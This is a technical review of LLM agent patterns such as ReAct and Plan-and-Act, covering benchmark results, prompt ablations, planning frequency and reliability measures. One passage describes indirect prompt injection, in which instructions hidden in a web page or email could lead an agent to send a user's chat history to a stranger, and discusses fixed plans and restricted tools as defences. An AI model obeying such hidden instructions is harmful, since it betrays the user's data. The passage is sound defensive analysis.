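The token saving in the second row comes from running the steps without a model reading the results in between, not from the plan itself. If a model has to turn each step into an action, a fixed plan uses slightly more tokens than ReAct. Replanning doubles token use because a planner and an executor both read the history at every step. If the executor read only the latest observation, the last figure would fall to 44,000.

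The gap widens on longer tasks, because ReAct's token total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With ten steps, ReAct reads 77,000 tokens and the fixed plan with the lowest total reads 14,000. On HotpotQA, Xu and colleagues measured 9,795 tokens per question for ReAct and 1,986 for ReWOO. Much of that difference came from worked examples, which ReAct sent again with every call. Reasoning models don't need those examples, so switching them from ReAct would save fewer tokens.

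Planning also takes time, though it may save time overall on complex queries. Guerin and Guerin ran 40 queries through ReAct and three versions of their own planning system, KAIJU, which can add steps to a plan while it is running. On simple queries, ReAct was fastest at 3.6 seconds, and the planning versions took between 3.9 and 5.1 seconds. On complex queries, ReAct took 28.9 seconds and two of the planning versions took 9.5 and 18.9, but the third, in which a model inspects every result, took 33.5. Each level of difficulty had only ten queries. The planning versions also used a smaller model for their checks, while ReAct used the larger one throughout, so some of the speed may have come from the smaller model.

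A plan can also keep an agent from skipping work. In one run, a ReAct agent had to find the current distance from the Moon to the Sun. Its only search hit a usage limit, and it answered from memory. The planning system ran both of its searches and calculated the distance from the results. In another run, a ReAct agent found that a Python package was missing and asked the user whether to install it. Guerin and Guerin treat this as a failure, since their system would have tried another approach without asking. Asking first may be better when an agent is spending a user's money.

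### Plan-and-Act

Most of these designs prompt a general-purpose model to plan. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on about 2,000 plans that had led to correct answers, and it matched GPT-3.5 as ReWOO's planner on three sets of questions. Erdogan, Lee and colleagues applied training on a larger scale to agents that use websites in *PLAN-AND-ACT* (March 2025). They argued that prompting could not make up for a model's lack of experience with such sites.

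Plan-and-Act has two models. The planner reads the request and the starting page and writes high-level steps. The executor reads the plan and the page's HTML and produces one action at a time, such as clicking element 15 or typing into a field. A step may take more than one action. In one example, creating a shipping report for a range of dates took five planned steps but seven actions, because opening the right report took two clicks and entering the range meant typing two dates.

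After every action, the planner reads the new page along with the earlier plans and actions and writes a new plan for the rest of the task. The plan also serves as a memory, because it can include details found along the way. For example, if the task is to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project, the plan can include that person's name only after the executor has opened the contributors page.

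In one example, a user asks how long it takes to walk from the Carnegie Museum of Art to a library at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). The executor searches a map site for "Library at CMU" and finds nothing. With a fixed plan, its next step would be to choose from the empty search results. The replanner instead changes the search to "Library near CMU". This lets the agent continue, but the new plan ends by reporting which library is closest, although the user asked for the walking time to one at the university.

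Erdogan and colleagues produced the training data in stages:

1. GPT-4o wrote new requests modelled on those in the benchmark's training set. An existing web agent attempted them, and a scoring model kept the runs it judged successful. This added 923 trajectories to the 1,113 training examples they already had.
2. GPT-4o read successful trajectories and worked backwards to a plan for each, noting which actions belonged to which step. Without a trajectory to work from, a model that had never seen the site tended to write plans that didn't fit it.
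3. A successful trajectory gives about eight examples for the executor but only one for the planner. To make up the difference, GPT-4o wrote 10,000 more pairs of requests and plans, using existing pairs as models. This took under an hour because no agent had to visit a site.
4. The researchers ran the system on a separate set of tasks, looked for patterns in its failures and had a model pick out related training examples. From these they generated another 5,000 plans.

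Plan-and-Act used a similar method to teach replanning and written reasoning. It gave a teacher model the correct action and asked it to write reasoning that would lead to that action. This reasoning was therefore written after the fact, and nobody checked whether it gave the real causes of the original agent's choices. When the trained system runs, the plan comes before the action and can influence it, but this doesn't show that executors keep to their plans.

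### How much of the gain comes from planning

The main results are for WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map service, so each task counts for about 0.6 percentage points. Both the planner and the executor started as Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each row from the third planner onwards adds something to the row above.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Executor trained on 1,113 examples | Executor also trained on 923 synthetic trajectories |
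|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85% | 36.36% | 36.97% |
| Untrained | 14.21% | 17.16% | 23.63% |
| Trained on 1,113 plans | 22.42% | 16.36% | 20.60% |
| Plus plans from synthetic trajectories | 24.24% | 27.28% | 30.30% |
| Plus 10,000 synthetic plans | 27.10% | 38.18% | 39.40% |
| Plus 5,000 targeted plans | 29.63% | 42.42% | 43.63% |
| Plus replanning after every action | 44.24% | 48.48% | 53.94% |
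| Plus written reasoning | not run | not run | 57.58% |

An untrained planner raises an untrained executor's success rate slightly, from 9.85% to 14.21%, but cuts a trained executor's by more than half, from 36.36% to 17.16%. Erdogan and colleagues suggest that plans written without knowledge of the sites confuse the executor. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the executors in the top row learned to work without plans. Still, a developer with a good web agent could make it much worse by adding an untrained planner.

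Training the planner on the original 1,113 plans didn't fix this, because it overfitted to them. The trained executors did better with a planner than without one only after the planner was trained on the 10,000 synthetic plans, and then by just three or four tasks. With all the fixed-plan training, the best executor reached 43.63%, 6.66 points above its score without a planner. Replanning added another 10.31 points, the largest single gain for that executor after its score with a planner had caught up with its score without one.

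How much planning appears to help depends on whether the executor or the planner is improved first. Training the executor alone adds 27 of the 48 points between the lowest and highest scores. But adding a fully trained planner that revises its plan after every action to an untrained executor adds 34 points, and training that executor then adds only about 10. Both kinds of training seem to teach much of the same knowledge about how the sites work, which either model can learn.

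Replanning also makes the system more like ReAct. The planner sees the result of every action and writes new text before the next one, much as a ReAct agent writes a thought. The remaining differences are that the text covers the rest of the task and that a separately trained model writes it. The table doesn't include a single agent with the same amount of training and written reasoning but no planner, so it doesn't show how much the separation itself helps.

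The nearest comparison is WebRL, an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B and trained by reinforcement learning, with no separate planner. It scored 49.1%, more than any of the agents with fixed plans but less than Plan-and-Act with replanning. WebRL also produced the synthetic trajectories for Plan-and-Act, so some of Plan-and-Act's skill may come from WebRL's training.

On the full WebArena benchmark, the Llama-70B version of Plan-and-Act scored 45.7%, the same as AgentOccam-Judge, an earlier agent that used GPT-4-Turbo with prompting alone. A version built on QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, scored 48.15%. On WebVoyager, which uses live websites, the QwQ version scored 81.36%, against 73.1% for the best earlier system in the comparison.

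Newer models do better without training on the sites. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-120b on WebArena-Lite as a plain ReAct agent, without such training. It completed 38.8% of the tasks, slightly more than the fine-tuned Llama executor without a planner and about four times as many as the untrained one. In their best method, the agent proposes several actions at each step, and another model chooses among them only when they differ. This method reached 47.9%, still below the trained Plan-and-Act system. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on a wide range of real websites, it raised the success rate from 22.6% to 32.0%. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of gpt-oss-120b, so these scores are not the upper limit for web agents.

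Lee and colleagues also tested Plan-and-Act with prompting alone and reported a score of 38.8%, identical to ReAct's. This is only weak evidence that the pattern adds nothing to a newer model without training, because some of the figures may be reporting errors. The Plan-and-Act scores also match ReAct's to the decimal at two larger computing budgets, and the paper gives two different scores for the same Plan-and-Act setting on another benchmark.

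### Fixed plans and injected instructions

Fixing a plan early limits what an attacker can make an agent do. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. A ReAct agent reads that text before choosing its next action, so a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to a stranger could become its next tool call. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) argue that hidden text cannot add a step to a plan that the agent finished before reading it. They support this with design reasoning, not measurements, and acknowledge that the data passed between steps remains exposed. If a plan to book a train ends with an email to the user, a tampered timetable could still change which train the agent books or put a harmful link in the email. An executor that is a model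 with access to every tool could also follow the hidden instructions directly, so they recommend giving it only the tool that the current step requires. Fixing the plan also makes the agent less flexible, because an agent that ignores unexpected instructions in what it reads must also ignore legitimate surprises, such as a notice that Friday's trains will leave from another station. Replanning restores that flexibility but loses the protection. Plan-and-Act's planner, for example, reads the latest page after every action, so an instruction hidden on that page can influence the next plan.

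## Experiments that vary the prompt: what thoughts and plans add to success

When Yao and colleagues deleted the thoughts from their worked examples, PaLM completed fewer ALFWorld games. A thought repeats the goal and proposes a next step, but it also adds text before the next action, and the comparison could not separate the effect of the content from the effect of the extra text. Later researchers kept the tasks the same and changed one property of the text at a time.

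### Moved, anonymised and placebo thoughts

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested ReAct again on ALFWorld, the household text game, using models newer than PaLM. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, extended the study and added a prompt without thoughts. They changed only the worked examples in the prompt. The agent copies the pattern of those examples, so if they contain empty thoughts, it writes empty thoughts too.

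One version gathered each example's thoughts into a single thought at the start, which works like a plan. Another did the same but anonymised the thought, so that "an apple" became "the object". The placebo version replaced every thought with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Two more versions added two failed actions to each example. In the paper's printed prompts, one of these has no thoughts, and the other has only a thought after each failure explaining why the action failed, for example because the agent isn't holding the apple.

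| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | 34.3% | 44.0% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| Thoughts between actions (ReAct) | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| All thoughts at the start, anonymised | 41.0% | 50.7% | 26.6% | 46.6% |
| Sentences in each thought reversed | 28.3% | 42.5% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
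| Placebo thoughts | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Failed actions, no thoughts | 43.3% | 47.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Failed actions, each explained | 41.6% | 44.7% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

The two GPT-3.5 models played 134 games with each prompt. GPT-4 and Claude Opus played 60, to save money.

Both papers conclude that ReAct's success depends very little on where the thoughts are or what they contain. The GPT-3.5-Turbo results fit the claim about content, since the placebo barely changed the model's score. Moving the thoughts to the start raised the score from 27.6% to 46.6%, but this is evidence about timing, because the agent still had the guidance and only got it earlier. Early guidance works in ALFWorld because only the agent changes anything in the house.

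For Claude Opus, however, the content of the thoughts clearly mattered a great deal. It won about 34 of its 60 games with ordinary thoughts and 18 (30%) with placebo thoughts, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The 95% confidence intervals in the later paper match a sample of 100 games for every model, so they are too narrow for Claude Opus, but intervals calculated for 60 games still don't overlap. Claude Opus also did worse with placebo thoughts than with none. Explanations of past failures, which are true but give no guidance on what to do next, lowered its win rate to the same 30%.

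Anonymising the opening thought is another test of content, and it lowered the scores of all four models by between 3 and 13 points. The placebo also did the most harm to Claude Opus and GPT-3.5-Instruct, the two models that had done better with ReAct than with no thoughts. (GPT-3.5-Instruct lost either 10 points or 4, because its ReAct score is 50.7% in the later paper and 44.7% in the earlier one.) GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 did worse with ReAct than with no thoughts. GPT-4 scored at least 60% with either prompt that had no thoughts. With thoughts it scored at most 40%, except in a further test where the examples went straight to the object without searching, in which it scored 53.3%.

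Thoughts can hinder an agent. In one run, a ReAct agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. It found the pencil, wrote that shelf 1 was empty and so it needed another shelf, then wrote that shelf 2 had a mug on it and so it needed an empty one. It never finished. With all the guidance in one opening thought, the agent completed the same task. Weaker models also had trouble turning thoughts into valid game commands. The action right after a thought was invalid about 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

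On WebShop, the simulated shop, every model scored between 1% and 9% with each of the same prompts, far below the 40% that Yao and colleagues reported for PaLM. Differences within that range could easily be chance, so these results are of little use for comparing the prompts.

### Examples that match the task

The change in the last row of the table had the largest effect. When both worked examples came from a different type of task, such as cooling an object when the agent had to clean one, no model's success rate reached 7%. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the agent succeeds by imitating a closely matching example, and that its apparent reasoning is mostly retrieval.

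Part of this collapse may simply be due to missing vocabulary. The prompt doesn't list the game's commands, so an agent learns them from the examples, and one that has seen only examples of cooling has never seen the command for cleaning. Two tasks that use the same commands provide better evidence. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success fell from 52% to 9% when it had to put two objects somewhere after seeing examples with one object. The weakness also appears outside ReAct. With all the guidance at the start, GPT-3.5-Turbo's success still fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when neither example matched the task.

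Another of their results needs more caution as evidence of extreme sensitivity to wording. Swapping the names of objects in the examples for synonyms cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1.6%. But the sample prompt shows that an automatic replacement of "pen" with "ballpointpen" had also turned "open" into "oballpointpen", so the examples showed the agent a command that doesn't exist.

These findings may not carry over to reasoning models. Prompted models in 2024 took the style of their thoughts from two examples, and most of the experiments above work by corrupting those examples. A reasoning model learns its style of thought in training and usually has no examples to corrupt. Output format also mattered far more in 2024. GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld with every prompt, largely because it added justifications that the game couldn't parse. Claude models scored zero until the researchers told them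 to output only one action, and the same instruction lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%. Structured tool calls now prevent most of these formatting problems. It is still unknown whether the content of a reasoning model's thoughts matters, and finding out takes a different kind of experiment.

### How often to plan

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, varied how often an agent writes a plan. Their reasoning starts from the value of replacing an old plan $p_{t-1}$ with a new one $p_t$. If $V$ is the reward the agent can expect from its current context $c_t$ onwards, the advantage of planning is

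$$A_{plan}(c_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[V(c_t,p_t)-V(c_t,p_{t-1})\right]$$

An agent should plan when this exceeds the cost. Besides tokens and time, they include a cost for instability, because an agent that keeps changing its plan may never carry one out:

$$C_{noise}=k\,f_p\,(1-\bar{Q}_p)$$

Here $f_p$ is how often the agent plans, $\bar{Q}_p$ is the average quality of the plans and $k$ is a constant. They did not calculate this cost during training, so the formula is an assumption about what goes wrong. It implies that frequent planning does the most damage when the plans are poor.

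They tested this in Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft that has 22 achievements to unlock. The larger model in the table, Llama-3.3-70B, had no extra training. The smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, was trained with reinforcement learning, in some cases after fine-tuning on example games.

| Agent | When it plans | Share of maximum reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, prompted | Never | 34.3% | 560 |
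| 70B, prompted | Every four steps | 37.9% | 11,511 |
| 70B, prompted | Every step | 34.9% | 38,836 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 27.4% | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 21.0% | 10,819 |
| 8B, fine-tuning first | Never | 29.8% | 878 |
| 8B, fine-tuning first | When it chooses | 38.7% | 1,714 |

Planning at every step used about 70 times as many tokens as never planning and gained almost nothing. Planning every four steps did best, but it beat never planning by less than one achievement per game. The pattern was clearer in a second test, in which the agent searches a graph while seeing only the nodes near it. The agent that planned at every step returned to the node it had just left more often than any other agent, which fits the idea that constant planning causes instability. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot.

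Paglieri and colleagues report a best planning frequency, or "Goldilocks" zone, in every environment, but the effect of planning more often depends on the model. Without further training, Llama-3.1-8B got sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the graph search when it planned at most about once, probably because the task was easy for it. Some of Gemini's losses in Crafter came from confusing the plan tag with the tags it was trained to use for reasoning.

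They go too far in treating planning at every step as equivalent to ReAct. Their prompt asked for a new high-level plan each time, whereas a ReAct thought can be as small as noting that the agent has found the knife. Their result also seems to conflict with Plan-and-Act, where replanning after every action brought a large gain. The instability formula may reconcile the two results, because Plan-and-Act's planner had trained on thousands of plans for the sites it was using, so its new plans were probably better than the ones they replaced.

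When told to plan only when necessary, a model tended to plan either always or never. Training it to choose when to plan worked, but only after fine-tuning on example games that included plans. In that fine-tuning, two copies of the small model learned from the same sequences of actions, one with the plans left in and one with them removed. The copy with plans reached 34.3% of the maximum reward and the other 28.6%. Later, when the researchers penalized the trained agent for every token of planning, it wrote fewer and shorter plans and scored about the same. They suggest that the agent had absorbed the planning into its weights. If so, the written plans helped the agent learn but became less necessary afterwards, and the later runs would show less of the strategy it was still following.

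### The form of the plan

In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) varied the form of a plan written once, at the start of the task. A planner wrote a list of subgoals, a checklist of requirements, pseudocode or a short narrative, and an executor used the plan to operate the websites in WebArena. They chose 158 tasks that an agent without a separate planner had failed in all 25 attempts, five with each of five models.

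They ran each combination five times and split the success rate into two factors. The achievement rate (AR) is the share of tasks the agent solved at least once. Solved-task consistency (STC) is the share of runs on those tasks that succeeded, so the success rate is $AR\times STC$. Suppose an agent tries three tasks five times each, solves one twice and never solves the others. Its achievement rate is 33.3%, its consistency is 40% and its success rate is 13.3%.

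The table shows the number of tasks solved at least once, followed by the consistency, for models that carried out their own plans.

| Model | Subgoal list | Checklist | Pseudocode | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8 tasks, 42% | 7 tasks, 35% | 7 tasks, 34% | 8 tasks, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 72B | 4 tasks, 85% | 8 tasks, 75% | 5 tasks, 80% | 6 tasks, 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 tasks, 53% | 12 tasks, 58% | 13 tasks, 43% | 12 tasks, 73% |

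The usual list of subgoals never had the highest overall success rate, but no other plan format was best for all three models, and the formats differed by only a few tasks. Using one model to plan and another to act sometimes helped more than changing the format. Gemini solved 17 tasks at least once when following GPT-4.1-mini's lists, the most of any combination. Its overall success rate was slightly higher with its own narrative plans because it succeeded more consistently. When Gemini wrote a new plan at every step, it solved 15 tasks but succeeded in only 39% of its runs on those tasks.

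Zambrano and colleagues attribute every success on these 158 tasks to planning, because the agent without a planner had failed all 25 attempts at each one. At least one planning setup solved 45 of the tasks. But the planning setups together made close to 200 attempts at each task, and an agent that solves a task 2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing 25 attempts in a row and a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200. Some of the 45 successes may therefore be due to chance. The consistency figures are more convincing, because an agent that could solve a task in most of its runs would be very unlikely to fail 25 times in a row. Running the agent without a planner again on the same tasks would show whether planning made the difference.

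### Checking every step of a plan

A success rate doesn't show whether a plan failed at its first step or its last. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 tasks written in a formal planning language that specifies exactly when each action is possible and what it changes. The models saw only a description in ordinary English, and software checked every action against the hidden formal version. Some tasks were classic puzzles about stacking blocks or delivering packages, while others involved moving hospital patients between wards or assigning traffic to servers. Ten had no solution, for example because the destination city had no truck.

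In the offline tests, the model had to write a complete plan before any action was carried out. In the online tests, an agent acted one step at a time and could inspect the current state at any point, but a single impossible action ended the run. The averages below cover four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each) on the 40 solvable tasks.

| Method | Average success | Tokens per task |
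|---|---|---|
| Offline: plan requested directly | 35% | 1,500 |
| Offline: chain of thought, then plan | 48% | 4,300 |
| Offline: Plan-and-Solve | 45% | 2,900 |
| Offline: list of constraints, then plan | 39% | 3,000 |
| Offline: draft, critique and revise | 34% | 7,100 |
| Offline: tree search over partial plans | 28% | 32,300 |
| Online: ReAct | 23% | 25,600 |
| Online: ReAct with written lessons | 21% | 28,700 |
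| Online: ReAct with a critic | 19% | 45,100 |

The methods that used the most tokens did worst. Tree search used about 22 times as many tokens as asking directly and lowered success for three of the four models. The critic used about 30 times as many. The methods that used fewer tokens look better, and chain of thought raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.5% to 77.5%. But with 40 tasks and one run of each, no difference between methods was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A difference would have had to be about 25 points to be significant. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method.

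Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also prove that an online agent can always do at least as well as an offline planner built on the same model, because it can read the whole task in four calls, write the same plan and carry it out within its budget. In practice, every model did worse online. Agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and in about two thirds of the solvable tasks they tried an impossible action, which ended the run. In ALFWorld, an agent that does this only gets the reply "Nothing happens". Ending the run therefore explains some of ReAct's low score here, but not all of it, because offline plans with an impossible step failed too.

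Written reasoning also didn't help the models notice when a task had no solution. They recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts, and 13 of those 32 were on one puzzle. All four models were deliberately chosen from those not trained for long reasoning, so these scores don't describe current agents. A new benchmark could still use the method, which catches a bad step even when the reasoning around it reads well.

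### Deleting old reasoning

In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on long office, coding, security and web tasks. After each step, they deleted some of the reasoning behind it but kept the action and its result. The agent therefore had its full reasoning for a step when choosing that step's action, but not when choosing later ones.

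Their main method uses a second model to estimate how predictable each block of reasoning is, then deletes the most predictable 80% of blocks. For comparison, they deleted random tokens or all of the reasoning. The table gives results for 80 tasks, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Reasoning deleted after each step | Average reward | Cut in total input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | |
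| Random 5% | 68.0 | 53.7% |
| Random 10% | 67.6 | 60.5% |
| Random 20% | 67.6 | 44.0% |
| Random 40% | 67.6 | 51.2% |
| Most predictable 80% of blocks | 73.8 | 17.0% |
| All | 71.8 | 63.6% |

Deleting a tenth of the reasoning cut the total input by more than half, far more than the deleted text could account for. A small deletion can change the next tool call, which changes what the agent reads and how many more steps it takes. The agent re-reads its history at every step, so a shorter run uses much less input. Wang and colleagues call this trajectory amplification. Chance may also explain part of the reduction, because the agent sampled at a high temperature and deleting 20% reduced the input less than deleting 10%, for no obvious reason.

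Most of the gain in reward came from the security tasks, where every kind of deletion helped, even the random 5%. On the full benchmark of 260 tasks, the main method raised the average score only from 69.9 to 71.8. The security score rose from 47.8 to 70.7, but the code score fell from 77.0 to 70.6, and scores in the other two areas also fell. Without security, the average fell from about 76 to 72, so the higher rewards don't show that agents are better off forgetting.

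In a smaller controlled test, researchers froze an office task partway through and varied how much of its past reasoning the agent could still read. The agent scored 0.872 with all of it or only the latest piece, 0.760 with everything except the latest piece, and 0.675 with none. In another test, the agent had already written its code to a file. Deleting its reasoning did not change the score, but the agent then wrote two and a half times as much new reasoning. When the researchers hid an error message the agent had already seen, it reran the command and got the same error in all nine trials.

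A reasoning model's past reasoning thus seems to work as temporary storage. Its content can matter a good deal while it holds a conclusion that exists nowhere else, but matters much less once that conclusion is in a file or a tool's output. In the train booking, the thought that rules out the 9:45 is useful until the agent puts the 8:15 in its booking call.

### From useful text to true reasons

All these experiments measure how useful the text is. If removing or replacing a piece of text lowers success by more than chance would explain, the text was contributing to success. But it may not give the real reason for any action. For example, the booking agent's thoughts could help it meet the noon deadline and still leave out the effect of list order.

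A null result is equally hard to interpret. If an agent books the right train just as often without its thoughts, it may be making the same comparison of fares and times internally. The thoughts may then have described that comparison accurately even though the agent did not need them to make it. Success rates also average over many decisions, so an agent can make different choices and still reach the same rate. To find out whether a particular action depended on a particular sentence, researchers have to change that sentence just before the agent acts.

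## Repeated runs and long tasks: how reliable the patterns are

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks, because every extra step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then $p^n$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to give the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate $s$:

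$$H_s(p)\approx\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, an agent's chance of completing a task falls to 50% after about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it takes about 693 steps to fall that far. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore lets the agent do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, though it would barely show on a test of single steps.

The formula also shows that the tasks an agent can complete reliably are much shorter than those it completes half the time. An agent with 99% accuracy per step can complete 69 steps half the time, but only 22 steps 80% of the time and 5 steps 95% of the time. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures progress by the length of software task that an agent completes half the time, counted in the hours a person would need. According to Sinha and colleagues, METR found in early 2025 that this length was doubling every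 seven months. The strongest agents now complete much longer tasks than they did then. But if errors come at a constant rate, an agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time reaches 99% success only on tasks of about seven minutes.

Real agents don't fit these assumptions exactly. They can recover from some errors. If the booking agent sends a date in the wrong format, the search tool returns an error message and the agent can try again. An agent that makes an error in 1% of its steps but repairs half of those errors can go about 138 steps before its success rate falls to half, twice as far as before. As with ADaPT, recovery works only if the agent notices the error and can undo it. Errors can also make later errors more likely, in which case the simple arithmetic is too optimistic.

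### When errors lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested this with an addition task. They gave the model a dictionary that assigns each five-letter word in a set a whole number from -99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the researchers supplied both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), the model could fail only in carrying out the steps.

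All the models except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had made a mistake in over half its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones from the same family, although the smaller ones could also do a single step.

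The decline could have come from the longer context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still below its starting level, so length alone caused some of the decline. The more errors they planted, the further accuracy fell. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text continues a history full of mistakes by making more of them. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 when their history was correct, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

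Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. First, reinforcement learning may train a model to get the task right rather than continue the pattern in its context. Second, their setup deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may have approached each turn afresh. If the second explanation is correct, current agents may have less protection, since the newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI keep their earlier reasoning by default.

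Telling a model to check its work helped less. The Gemma3 models did better at first when the prompt told them to recheck the total on every turn, but the checks filled their context sooner, and they then did worse. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better. Leaving out the earlier turns is safe in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but an agent's most recent turns rarely contain everything it needs.

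Reasoning also let models do far more steps at once. When given many words in a single turn and required to reach 80% accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning couldn't handle more than six words, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, handled over 100. GPT-5 handled 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These are 2025 models. Adding numbers is also much simpler than operating a website, where a step can fail in many ways.

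Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in ordinary agents by reading other researchers' notes on failed runs. They judged that about 48% of the failures on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA resembled it. (GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning.) This is weaker evidence than the controlled test, because an agent may repeat an action only when it has found no better one.

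### Succeeding every time

A customer-service agent has to handle the same kind of request correctly day after day. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure this. In the benchmark, a language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a company's rules while using tools that read and change its database. Software then compares the final database with the correct one. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to call tools, describes the retail part as having 115 tasks, including returns, exchanges and address changes, and 15 tools, 7 of which can alter data.

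If an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass^k is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts at a task in which every attempt succeeded. With six successes in eight attempts, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 54%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. The similarly named pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, so it rises as $k$ increases, while pass^k falls.

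GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the share of tasks completed in all eight attempts, was under 25%. That drop is steep, but it would be much steeper, to about 2%, if every task had the same 61% chance of success on each attempt. The agent's successes must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks. For example, an agent would get roughly these two figures if it always solved a quarter of the tasks and solved each of the others a little under half the time.

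Newer agents show the same concentration. *DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a ReAct agent with Claude Opus 4.5 three times on each of 165 GAIA questions. The agent answered 61.6% correctly on an average attempt and 70.9% correctly at least once. These figures imply that it answered between 43% and 57% of the questions correctly all three times. That share would be 23% if every attempt at every question had the same independent chance of success. Trying again therefore helps less than the single-run rate suggests, because many failures recur. The low sampling temperature of 0.1 probably contributed by making the attempts more alike.

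### Consistency, robustness and predictability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that repeated success is only one part of reliability. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, they also ask whether an agent copes with changed conditions and whether its confidence predicts its success. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on GAIA and on τ-bench's airline tasks. The GAIA agent ran a ReAct loop.

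They ran each task five times. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$, outcome consistency over $T$ tasks is

$$C_{out}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. For predictability, the agent is asked after each task how confident it is. The score is 1 minus the average of $(c_i-y_i)^2$, where $c_i$ is the agent's stated confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

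| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome each time | Five runs of each task | Low for all models |
| Same actions each time | Compare the types of action and their order across runs | Similar types of action, but in a varying order |
| Copes with faults and new formats | Make tools fail at random, rename fields, change date formats | Most models close to the maximum |
| Copes with rewording | Five paraphrases of each instruction | Large differences between models |
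| Confidence matches the success rate | Compare stated confidence with results | Clear improvement in recent models |
| Confidence separates successes from failures | Check whether successes get higher confidence | Better on τ-bench, no clear gain on GAIA |

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved much more than the combined reliability score, which rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Oddly, agents handled broken tools well but could still fail when someone reworded the request. The most important result for users may be that the agents' confidence was poor at separating successes from failures. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always says it is 80% confident is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

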